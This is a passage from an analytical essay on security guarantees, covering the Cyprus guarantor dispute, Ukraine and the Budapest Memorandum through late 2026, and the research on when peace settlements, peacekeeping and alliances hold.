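The two communities drew opposite lessons from 1974. Most Greek Cypriots regard Turkey's right to intervene as the main threat to their safety. Turkish Cypriots remember that neither Britain nor the UN restored their rights after 1963, and that Turkey was the only guarantor that came. *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role* (Hürriyet Daily News, July 2026) reports the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, as saying that neither his side nor Turkey will accept a deal that gives up Turkey's guarantor rights. *Cyprus shouldn't become Crete*, a Turkish newspaper column by Adasoy (2026), defends the same position by comparing Cyprus to Crete. The great powers took Crete under their protection as a self-governing island in 1898, but it joined Greece in 1913, and its last Muslims had to leave in the population exchange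 of 1923.

In April 2004 Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted on a UN plan for a federation that would have kept the Treaty of Guarantee. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots accepted it, but 76 percent of Greek Cypriots rejected it, partly because it kept the guarantee and let Turkish troops stay for years. Cyprus joined the European Union a week later. According to the opinion on the Turkish ministry's site, the treaty's ban on union with "any State" prohibited membership, but the European Commission had dismissed similar objections from the Turkish Cypriots in 1993. Greek Cypriots could now also argue that an EU member does not need outside guarantors.

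The two sides came closest to a settlement in 2017. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2017) describes two years of talks, with 70 meetings between the leaders, that ended in a conference at Crans-Montana in Switzerland. At the conference, one group of negotiators discussed territory, property and power-sharing, and the other, which included the guarantors, discussed security. Neither group would make concessions until the other had made progress, so on June 30 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed settling six major issues as one package. He told the parties that the existing guarantees, in particular the right to intervene alone, were "unsustainable".

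By the last night, the two sides had nearly agreed on how to share federal power, and Guterres thought an agreement on territory was within reach. But they failed to complete the package at a dinner on July 6, and the conference closed early the next morning. Guterres attributed the failure to a lack of trust and determination. The Turkish Cypriot Ministry of Foreign Affairs blamed Greek Cypriot intransigence, and the Greek Cypriots blamed Turkey for refusing to give up its troops and its right to intervene. Both accounts may be partly true. Turkish Cypriots would have had to give up their protector before knowing whether the new federation would work, and Greek Cypriots would have had to share power while a foreign army stayed on the island. Walter found the same difficulty in disarmament after civil wars.

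### What could replace it?

In 2017 Guterres proposed a new security system and a body to monitor the settlement, in which the three guarantors would still play a part. Their prime ministers would decide the future of the Greek and Turkish troops. Kareklas would prefer no Greek or Turkish guarantee, but if one proves necessary, he suggests rewriting the treaty to expressly rule out unilateral military intervention. Riza wants the guarantors to press their own communities. Turkey, for example, would tell the Turkish Cypriots that it cannot support a separate state.

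All these ideas would make it harder for a kin state to abuse its position, but they leave open who would protect the Turkish Cypriots if the federation broke down as the republic did in 1963. Monitors could report a breach quickly but could not stop one. If each guarantor needed another's consent to use force, the guarantee would become largely collective, and in 1974 Britain refused to act when a fellow guarantor asked it to. A new arrangement would probably need a penalty that does not depend on Turkey, such as automatic cuts in European Union funds for a side that shut the other out of government.

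Guterres visited the island in late July 2026 and announced plans for an enlarged meeting, which would include the guarantors. According to IANS's *UN Chief Announces New Cyprus Peace Meeting Plans* (2026), he wanted enough preparation to avoid another inconclusive meeting. The Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides, Erhurman clash over failed New York meeting* (2026) reports that a proposed meeting in New York fell through in September, and that the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, gave conflicting accounts of the reason. On November 9 the two leaders agreed to open two new crossing points between the north and the south.

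Guterres is due to meet both leaders in New York on December 10, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York*. A presidential spokesman says in Sigmalive's *Κυπριακό* (2026) that the Greek Cypriot side wants the enlarged meeting to follow before Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, and wants talks to resume where they stopped in 2017. Erhürman has promised to work for a solution in close consultation with Turkey, Euronews' *UN envoy pushes for renewed Cyprus talks before end of 2026* (2026) reports. At the start of December the UN had still not chosen Guterres's successor.

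## The Budapest Memorandum and Ukraine's search for a guarantee, 1994 to 2026

Ukraine complains that most of the outside powers promised it too little, whereas Greek Cypriots fear a guarantor with the power to invade. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders but not to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and in late 2026 negotiators were still arguing over what a stronger promise would contain.

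### What Ukraine held and what it received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn and Bunn (2020), in *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, count 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and some 2,000 strategic warheads. Moscow had removed the smaller tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992.

Ukraine could not fire the missiles because Moscow kept operational control. But Ukraine had the scientists and industry to develop what it lacked fairly quickly. By mid-1993, many of the missile units on its territory, including some that guarded warheads, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, and it was reportedly trying to take over the control systems.

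Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, doubts that Ukraine could have kept the nuclear weapons. In the Newsweek article *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), he said that most of the facilities for maintaining the warheads were in Russia, that replacing them would have cost a huge amount, and that NATO and the European Union would probably have kept their distance from a nuclear Ukraine. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. Pifer's practical points are hard to rebut, so the weapons were probably worth more to Ukraine in bargaining than in a war.

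Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* reports that Ukraine's parliament made security guarantees a condition of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars new nuclear powers. Ukraine also wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads. Russia wrote off energy debts and, with American financial backing, supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants. The United States paid for dismantling the missiles and for housing officers who were no longer needed. By 1996 all the warheads were in Russia. Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if another party broke its commitments, much as the powers had lost their leverage over Romania once they recognized it in 1880.

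### The six paragraphs

Clinton, Boris Yeltsin of Russia, John Major of Britain and Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine signed the memorandum in Budapest on December 5, 1994. The table summarizes the text in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994).

| Paragraph | What the three powers promised Ukraine | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
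| 1 | To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Restraint |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows | Restraint |
| 3 | Not to use economic pressure to bend its sovereign decisions to their own interests | Restraint |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons | Security Council action |
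| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies | Restraint |
| 6 | To consult if a question arose about these commitments | Consultation |

Four of the memorandum's six paragraphs cover only what each power would itself refrain from doing. The United States and Britain promised not to attack Ukraine, which nobody expected them to do, but they did not promise to make Russia keep its word. They were hardly guarantors in the sense used for Belgium or Cyprus. The memorandum also included no monitor and no penalty.

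Paragraph 4 offered help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and the most natural reading of the paragraph covers only aggression with nuclear weapons. Much of the rest of the memorandum repeated promises the three powers had already made in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on borders and human rights.

### Assurance or guarantee?

Ukraine pushed for legally binding guarantees, but the United States refused to take on a new defense obligation, and Russia did not want Ukraine to have an American guarantee. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the memorandum as a deliberately ambiguous solution to this deadlock.

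The English text offers "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that normally mean "guarantees". Pifer noticed the problem in early 1994, when the same wording appeared in drafts. On instructions from Washington, he had the Russian and Ukrainian delegations state for the record that they understood the word in its English sense. "We wanted nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment," he told Newsweek.

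NV's *Budapest Memorandum was mistranslated into Ukrainian, Kyslytsya said* reports that Serhiy Kyslytsya, a senior aide to Ukraine's president, has called the Ukrainian wording a mistranslation. That is too simple, because the Ukrainian, Russian and English texts are equally authentic. Russian diplomats routinely use the same word for "guarantees" and "assurances", and so do the French, and the UN's French translation of the title uses "garanties". In any case, the title's wording could not create a duty that none of the six paragraphs contains. The wording mattered more in politics, because Ukrainians who had demanded guarantees could read that they had received them, while members of the US Congress could read that their country had given none.

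Lawyers still dispute whether the memorandum is a binding treaty or a political promise, and Ukraine registered it with the United Nations only in October 2014. The dispute matters little in judging Russia's conduct, because the UN Charter already prohibited Russia from attacking Ukraine.

### Crimea and the consultation Russia declined

Ukraine could have complained under paragraph 3 in August 2013, when Russian customs officers held up its exports to discourage it from signing a trade agreement with the European Union. The more serious breach came in February 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea after mass protests in Kyiv drove out President Viktor Yanukovych, whom Russia supported. Russia annexed the peninsula in March.

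The United States, Britain and Ukraine called a consultation under paragraph 6 and met in Paris on March 5, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, declined to take part. President Vladimir Putin had said the day before that if the change of power in Kyiv was a revolution, it had produced a new state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. Chamberlain had used similar reasoning about Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Putin's argument would let any state escape a promise by denying that its neighbor's new government was legitimate.

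Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. The General Assembly backed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, but it could not order Russia out. Western governments imposed sanctions and trained Ukrainian troops, and the United States later supplied lethal weapons. None of this stopped the war that Russia fueled in the eastern region of Donbas, which had killed about 13,000 people by early 2020.

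On February 19, 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky invoked the memorandum at a conference in Munich and asked for a new consultation. Russia invaded five days later and vetoed another Security Council resolution the day after that. Western governments greatly increased their aid but sent no troops to fight.

In the earlier model's terms, the cost of acting (*c*) was extremely high because fighting Russia risked nuclear war. Russia could safely assume that no foreign army would defend Ukraine, so it had only sanctions and Western weapons to fear, and it probably underestimated both in 2022.

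### Russia's claim to protect Russian-speakers

Russia justified seizing Crimea partly as a way to protect Russians and Russian-speakers. Ethnic Russians were a majority there, and many of them distrusted the new government in Kyiv, with some reason. On February 23, 2014, Ukraine's parliament voted to repeal a law that had given Russian official status in many regions. The acting president refused to sign the repeal, but later laws restricted the use of Russian in schools and public life. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, criticized Ukraine for treating Russian less favorably than European Union languages.

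International monitors did not find the persecution that Russia described. Astrid Thors, the High Commissioner on National Minorities, visited in March 2014 and found no evidence of threats to Russian-speakers' rights in Crimea. The UN human rights office reported in April that some attacks on ethnic Russians had occurred but were "neither systematic nor widespread". It added that greatly exaggerated stories of such attacks had helped create a climate of fear before Crimea's referendum on joining Russia.

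In February 2022 Putin accused Ukraine of genocide in Donbas. Three weeks later the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for this and ordered Russia to suspend its invasion. Russia ignored the order. UN monitors had counted 25 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2021, including both sides of the front line.

Russia also had a peaceful remedy. In July 2021 it sued Ukraine at the European Court of Human Rights, partly over the treatment of Russian-speakers, but it stopped pursuing the case after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice found that Russia had itself broken the UN convention against racial discrimination in its handling of Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea.

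Many writers compare this to Germany's use of German minorities in the 1930s. In both cases a kin state exaggerated real grievances and demanded territory instead of a remedy. But most Sudeten Germans voted for a party that came to demand annexation, whereas Zelensky, whose first language is Russian, won about 73 percent of the vote across Ukraine in 2019. Many Russian-speakers have fought against the invasion, which destroyed much of Mariupol, a largely Russian-speaking city.

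The Kremlin does not consistently present protecting Russian-speakers as its main motive. On November 29, 2026, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that European governments wanted to send troops to Ukraine after a settlement and said this was "the very reason" Russia had launched the war, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says European Push To Deploy Troops to Ukraine Is Hindering Peace* (2026). Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on treaties, likewise told Newsweek that Russia was concerned with its own security and did not want NATO to encircle it. If security is the real aim, better treatment of Russian-speakers would not have satisfied Russia.

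### Broken by one signatory, or kept by the others?

Ukrainian officials often treat the memorandum as a promise that all three powers failed to keep. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine says that none of the signatories acted to restrain Russia or enforce the terms. The opposing view is that only Russia broke the memorandum, because the other two powers had never promised to defend Ukraine.

The text supports the second view. Britain and the United States did not attack Ukraine. They called the consultation and went to the Security Council in 2014, although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Their sanctions and arms supplies went beyond what the six paragraphs required, so the encyclopedia's verdict is too harsh.

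Ukraine's case rests on what its negotiators had reason to expect. Pifer recalls that when they asked what would happen if Russia broke its word, the Americans said they would not send the 82nd Airborne paratroop division, but "we will do things". Nobody discussed what those things would be. Pifer and Kuchma both describe a clear commitment problem. Pifer says the Americans were thinking of Yeltsin's Russia, which accepted Ukraine's independence within its 1991 borders. Kuchma says he trusted the international order and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin.

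Budjeryn and Bunn report that Pifer and the Ukrainian negotiator Borys Tarasyuk agree that the memorandum's text did not oblige the United States to fight. They also agree that its spirit required a keen interest in Ukraine's security, and that the West should have done more before and after 2014. Earl Russell drew much the same line between legal and moral duty over Luxembourg in 1867. Clinton seemed to accept the moral duty on December 5, 2026, when he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had "every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours", as NV's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reports.

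The United States does not appear to have deceived Ukraine's government, which knew that no troops would come. But the vague wording made the agreement easier to accept in 1994 and allowed the parties to disagree in 2014 about what it required. More precise terms, such as a list of the sanctions that would follow an attack and the weapons Ukraine would receive, would have given Russia a better idea of the penalty and Ukraine a clearer claim to help. It is doubtful that Washington would have agreed to such terms.

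### From Istanbul to "Article 5-like" protection

In the spring of 2022, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators in Istanbul drafted a treaty under which several powers, including Russia, would guarantee a neutral Ukraine. Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. It could then have vetoed Ukraine's defense against a Russian attack, which would have made this an even stricter collective guarantee than Luxembourg's. Ukraine rejected this condition.

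Ukraine later signed security agreements with many Western governments. The agreements promised weapons, money and quick consultations, but no troops, if Ukraine was attacked again. Britain and France meanwhile organized a "Coalition of the Willing" to plan a force that would enter Ukraine after a ceasefire.

The American proposals borrow from Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Each ally must assist whatever the others do, so the guarantee is several rather than collective. But each ally decides what action it considers necessary, and that action need not be military. NATO's promise is believable largely because the alliance has shared commands, joint plans and troops stationed in exposed member states. Copying Article 5's wording would not give Ukraine any of these.

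After Putin met Donald Trump in Alaska in August 2025, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said that Russia had accepted "Article 5-like protection" for Ukraine. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and Witkoff's fellow negotiator, made a similar claim in Berlin on November 19, 2026. Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026) reports that Zelensky, who took Article 5 to mean partner forces on Ukrainian soil, doubted whether the Americans understood it the same way. When he asked whether the guarantee would include American troops, Washington said no, according to NV's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026). Political analysts warned in the Ukrainian magazine Focus that the result could be another Budapest Memorandum, because the Americans seemed to want to consult first on whether to intervene at all.

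Ukraine also wants a vote in Congress. Kyslytsya said in February 2026 that Congress must ratify the document and that both the Ukrainian and English versions must say "guarantee", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian and English versions of security guarantees document*. *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Kushner has since accepted that any guarantee would go to lawmakers, but says it must be unlikely ever to be used. Ratification would make the promise harder for a later president to abandon, though it could not force that president to send troops. Ratification could also stall in the Senate, as it did for the Polish minority treaty after 1919.

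### Troops, territory and the talks of late 2026

Putin rejected foreign troops again after meeting Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, and Peskov told Russian reporters on November 25 that any foreign contingent was "absolutely" unacceptable, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. If Kushner is right, Russia will tolerate a strong written promise but not the soldiers who would make it credible. Troops already in Ukraine would serve as a trip wire, as British troops did in Zimbabwe. Russia may also sincerely regard Western troops near its border as a threat. Either way, Pifer thinks that guarantees within Russia's limits would be meaningless.

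Even with troops, the guarantors might not fight. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued in September 2025 that a guarantee would mean being ready to start a war with Russia. *I don't see anyone willing to fight with Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports him saying that anyone willing to do that could begin at once, and that he saw nobody willing. He thought that a guarantee nobody trusted would be worse than none, and that money and weapons for Ukraine's own army mattered more. His argument has some force, because Ukraine can use its own army without waiting for another government's decision. But a country that will not join the present war may still be willing to deter a future one, since it hopes never to have to fight.

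The concessions Ukraine would make in return for a guarantee are also in dispute. Russia demands the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that it has failed to capture, and wants NATO to pull its forces in Eastern Europe back to 1997 levels. American officials recently asked whether Ukraine would give up all of Donbas in return for full NATO membership. Grégoire Roos of Chatham House, a research institute in London, called this offer a possible "Trojan horse" for a deal that would give Russia a veto over European security. Ukraine would lose defensible land immediately and would not know whether its allies would honour the guarantee until it was attacked again.

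Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced no breakthrough, but they did lead to what both sides called their largest prisoner exchange, according to The Irish Times' *US envoys to meet Putin and Zelenskiy after peace talks end* (2026). *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that American envoys have told both sides this may be the last realistic chance of a deal before a new Congress limits what the administration can offer. Kuchma told Newsweek that the next agreement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". On November 21 Zelensky said he had still seen nothing concrete in writing. On December 1 Peskov said that security guarantees should be discussed in "absolute silence", according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

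## What research since 1980 says about when guarantees hold

A single case such as Ukraine's rarely shows why a guarantee failed, because the guarantor's interests, the wording of the promise and the danger of a wider war all affect the outcome together. Since 1980 political scientists have tried to separate these factors by comparing many promises. They have useful statistics on peace settlements and military alliances, but for guarantees of minority rights they rely mostly on comparisons of a few cases.

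### Peace settlements with and without a guarantor

Walter tested her argument about outside enforcers on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of these wars, and in 16 of those they drafted at least a ceasefire, so agreeing on terms was not the main obstacle. She counted a settlement as successful only if both sides had bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organized group, and the war did not resume for five years.

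She counted any outside promise to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty as a guarantee. The weakest kind was a public pledge by a foreign leader, and the strongest was at least 10,000 troops. All six negotiated settlements with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the 11 attempts without one. The two that succeeded without one, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her theory because neither side there had a large partisan army to disband. Guarantees also predicted success better than the length and cost of the war, mediation, or whether the fighting was ethnic or religious.

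Chance is an unlikely explanation. If guarantees made no difference, the probability that all six guaranteed cases would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440. But outsiders may have offered guarantees mainly where peace was already likely. Walter also counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee "if they brought peace", which makes part of the result true by definition. She counted Lebanon in 1976 as a success, although most historians date the end of that war to 1990. If Lebanon were counted as a failure, five of the six guaranteed cases would still have succeeded, compared with only two of the 11 others.

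The more serious limitation for minorities is that Walter counted a settlement as a success if civil war did not return. Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement qualifies, even though from 1983 the new government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, most of them from the Ndebele minority, and Britain, the guarantor, did not intervene.

### What peacekeepers add

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) examines whether peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present. It compares the risk of renewed war with and without peacekeepers after about 110 truces and other endings of civil wars between 1947 and 1999, allowing for factors such as the war's death toll, its length and whether one side had won. In the table, 1.00 means no difference, and 0.32 means the risk was 68 percent lower.

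| Comparison with similar cases without peacekeepers | 1947–99 | 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Any mission, while it is present | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Any mission, including the years after it leaves | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Unarmed or lightly armed observers, while present | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Traditional peacekeeping troops, while present | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Missions that also run elections or rebuild institutions, while present | 0.72 | 0.47 |
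| Missions authorized to use force without consent, while present | 1.88 | 0.57 |

The 0.68 in the first row could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is much better for the period after the Cold War. The figures for separate types of mission are based on few cases, so they are less certain than those for all missions together.

Fortna also found that missions with the parties' consent tended to go to the harder cases, where neither side had won and there was often no formal treaty. A simple comparison of cases with and without peacekeepers would therefore make peacekeeping look less useful than it is.

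Missions authorized to use force did no better than the others, and over the whole period they may have done worse. This counts against the view that a guarantor protects people mainly by threatening to fight. But all these missions went to wars with at least three factions, so they may have had the hardest cases. In an interview (Legatis 2011, *Q&A*), Fortna said that peacekeepers increase the drawbacks of returning to war and the benefits of peace, and ease each side's fears about the other's intentions.

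Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, found that war was less likely to resume when the UN sent more soldiers, but that other personnel did not have the same effect. This is hard to reconcile with Fortna's good results for observers. Perhaps small observer missions work where both sides want peace and mainly need information, while larger forces are needed where one side might attack.

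Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* found a similar benefit after wars between states. In 2020 she, Walter and Lise Howard reviewed the field in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They concluded that the link was very strong despite well-known problems with the data, and that researchers should now ask which practices and mandates work.

### Why estimates of alliance reliability differ

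A defense pact is also a guarantee, with the ally as guarantor. The political scientist Alan Sabrosky found in 1980 that states joined their allies in war only 27 percent of the time, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defense research institute. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) arrived at 74.5 percent in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*.

The difference comes mostly from what they counted as a promise. Leeds and her colleagues read the treaties and found that many applied only to a particular enemy or region, or did not require fighting at all. A state that had promised neutrality and stayed neutral had kept its word, but Sabrosky's method did not give it credit. The Southeast Asia treaty, for instance, obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so it did not apply when India and Pakistan went to war in 1971. (Researchers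 do count that war against the United States, because of a separate agreement with Pakistan.)

In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann applied the newer method to a longer period and found a lower rate, 50 percent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, about two-thirds.

| Study | Period | What counts as a kept promise | Share kept |
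|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty specified | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty specified | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defense pacts | 1816–2003 | Fighting beside the ally | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several definitions, with updated data | About 67% |

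Most of the decline in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures comes from the years after 1945. Allies in defense pacts kept 36 of 59 promises (61 percent) before 1945 but only 6 of 43 (14 percent) afterward, as calculated from Storm's numbers. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also found that alliances became less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members, but they traced the low figure for large alliances to a few closely related cases.

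Some of the recorded failures are questionable. Storm identifies five occasions between 1945 and 2003 when, according to the data, the United States failed to defend an ally. Two are from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had treaties with both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted supplies to islands that China was shelling. China did not take the islands, but the dataset still records a broken promise because the United States did not enter the war.

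Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to violate an alliance if their power or political system had changed since they signed it. This fits the earlier model, in which a promise weakens because the guarantor's circumstances change. She also found democracies more reliable. However, Nieman and Gibler, writing for the website Political Violence at a Glance, report that this advantage disappears after accounting for how dangerous each state's surroundings are, and that allies in risky regions break more promises whatever their form of government.

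It is less clear whether one broken promise makes a guarantor's other promises less credible. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Replication Data for: Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, point out that a new challenger must first change its opinion of the guarantor after watching an earlier crisis, and then expect the guarantor to behave the same way in a different one. China might, for example, decide that American caution over Ukraine is a poor guide to how the United States would act over Taiwan.

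### The promises that nobody tests

All these studies of alliances are subject to a selection effect. Researchers can observe only the promises that someone challenges, and challengers prefer to attack states whose guarantors look weak.

Suppose 100 states have strong guarantees and 100 have weak ones, and that without any guarantee, attackers would strike 60 states in each group.

| | Strong guarantees | Weak guarantees | All |
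|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that the guarantor would act | 90% | 20% | 55% on average |
| Attacks without a guarantee | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Attacks with the guarantee | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks in which the guarantor acts | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The guarantees prevented half of all attacks, and the strong ones prevented 50 of the 60 that would otherwise have occurred. The average guarantor would have acted 55 percent of the time. But the record omits the prevented attacks. Guarantors acted in 19 of the 60 attacks that did occur, or 32 percent, so a historian who studies only those attacks may conclude that guarantees are nearly worthless.

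Real data probably contain some of this bias. By Storm's count, war tested 53 percent of the defense alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. No test of NATO would enter Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which do not count because the attackers were not a state.

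A guarantee may go untested because nobody wanted to attack, rather than because it was strong. A weak guarantee can also be missing from a list of wars because the protected party gave in without fighting, as Czechoslovakia did when its ally France abandoned it at Munich. A state that doubts its ally has good reason to compromise, and *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, a statistical study of disputes involving members of defensive alliances, suggests that this is a general pattern. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate.

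The two biases push the published rates in opposite directions, and nobody knows their exact sizes, so the rates are poor estimates of the chance that a particular guarantor will act.

### Do outside backers make minorities demand more?

Walter's guarantors make a settlement easier to accept. In *Ethnic Bargaining* (2007), Erin Jenne looks instead at outsiders who back the minority, and argues that its leaders set their demands according to the support they expect from abroad. Leaders with a powerful backer may demand autonomy or secession even when the government is making concessions, while those without one often settle for modest rights even when the government treats the minority badly.

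Her evidence includes the Sudeten Germans, whose main parties cooperated with the Czechoslovak state in the later 1920s and turned toward separation as Nazi Germany's support for them grew. She also compares the Hungarians and Albanians of Serbia in the 1990s, who faced the same government but made very different demands. Grievances alone cannot easily explain these differences.

One objection to Jenne's theory is that kin states may give more help to movements because they are already growing, as Germany did when it began paying Henlein's party. Economic conditions also changed at the same time as foreign support, and it is hard to know what leaders privately expected. The theory explains changes in minorities' demands better than why minorities become discontented.

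Guarantees can still be useful under the theory. When a guarantor enforces a fixed set of rights in a signed agreement, the minority gets no extra help by asking for more, but its leaders have a reason to keep asking if a backer supports whatever the minority asks for.

In *Nested Security* (2015), Jenne compared mediation by the League of Nations with mediation by European organizations after the Cold War. The League cases included German and Hungarian minorities, the Åland Islands, Memel and Danzig. The post-Cold War cases included disputes over Russian-speakers in the Baltic states, Albanians in Macedonia, Montenegro's separation from Serbia and the Serbs of northern Kosovo. She concluded that mediators could calm a dispute inside a country only if the surrounding region was stable. A mediator might therefore succeed at first and fail later when a kin state or great power became involved.

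This helps explain why similar methods worked for Åland but not for the Sudetenland. But if neighboring governments have already made peace, the mediator may deserve little of the credit. The European organizations could also offer membership, an advantage unrelated to regional stability. Judith Kelley, in *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004), found that governments in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania changed their minority policies much more readily when membership depended on it than when outsiders relied on persuasion. The European Union could use that incentive only until a country joined.

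### When a group expects rescue

Alan Kuperman took the argument about foreign support further in a 2008 article on the Balkans. He argued that the prospect of humanitarian intervention creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take bigger risks. A weak group that expects its government to retaliate brutally and outsiders to come to the rescue may start a revolt it cannot win. If rescue arrives late or not at all, the group suffers more than if it had never hoped for help. Kuperman based this partly on interviews with Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders.

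A vague promise of rescue is dangerous because it can lead a group to overestimate its chance of being rescued and revolt by mistake. Suppose a group values a successful revolt at 100, a defeat at –50 and staying quiet at 0, and has a 10 percent chance of winning alone. The expected value of revolt is 0.1 × 100 – 0.9 × 50 = –35, so it stays quiet. If it believes there is a 50 percent chance of a rescue that ensures victory, its chance of winning rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 percent. The expected value becomes 0.55 × 100 – 0.45 × 50 = 32.5, so it revolts. But if the true chance of rescue is only 20 percent, the expected value is –8, and the group should have stayed quiet.

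Critics, including Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams, doubt that the expectation of rescue encourages revolt in many cases. They saw no increase in rebellions as governments spoke more about a responsibility to protect civilians, though an increase would be expected if hope of rescue were a major cause. People threatened with massacre also differ from drivers who are careless because they have insurance, since rescue cannot bring back the dead. Kosovo's Albanians had campaigned mostly without violence for years before the armed revolt, and had won very little.

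Kuperman has probably identified a real influence on some leaders, but his cases cannot show how often it decides whether a group fights. Even if he is right, outsiders need not abandon protection. He suggested that they refuse to help rebels unless the government's response was disproportionate, and that they give more support to peaceful movements. The League applied a mild version of this safeguard by refusing petitions that asked for separation from the state.

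### Do minority guarantees depend on powerful states?

In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), Stephen Krasner compared promises to religious and national minorities from the seventeenth century to the wars in Yugoslavia. He concluded that outside pressure worked only where powerful states had both the will and the means to enforce a promise. Elsewhere, minorities depended on whether their own rulers wanted to keep it. He argued that the League's treaties mostly failed because many of the bound governments had signed unwillingly and the great powers would not force them to comply.

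This fits the League's failure to protect Iraq's Assyrians, but "will" is hard to test. If researchers infer a power's lack of will from its inaction, no case can disprove the theory. A fair test would have to measure the power's interests before the breach, for example by its trade, bases or alliances.

Krasner's argument also gives too little weight to weaker enforcers. In Upper Silesia, Poland restrained a much stronger Germany because it could retaliate against its own German minority. The Strasbourg court has no army, yet governments usually pay the compensation it orders. A power with the will and means to enforce a guarantee also may not act for the minority's benefit. Bismarck had both in 1879, but used his leverage to get a better price for Romanian railways.

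### Eight conditions that future studies could test

The evidence suggests eight conditions under which a guarantee is more likely to hold. Hardly anyone has tested them together, and some conflict. For example, a guarantor with a large stake may also want the territory. The ratings below reflect how much evidence there is and how closely it concerns minorities.

| The guarantee should hold more often if | Support | Main evidence and gaps |
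|---|---|---|
| The guarantor has its own stake in the promise | Moderate | Many cases fit, such as Britain's decision to fight for Belgium. Few studies measure the stake independently of the decision to act. |
| Acting costs the guarantor little | Moderate to strong | Nieman and Gibler find more broken alliances in dangerous regions. The evidence concerns wars, not schools or languages. |
| The guarantor has people on the spot | Strong for preventing renewed war, limited for rights | Fortna and Hultman and colleagues find large benefits from peacekeepers, but they measure war, not discrimination. |
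| The guarantors agree, or can act without one another | Moderate | The League Council's need for unanimity let accused states block action. The statistics on large alliances depend on a few related cases. |
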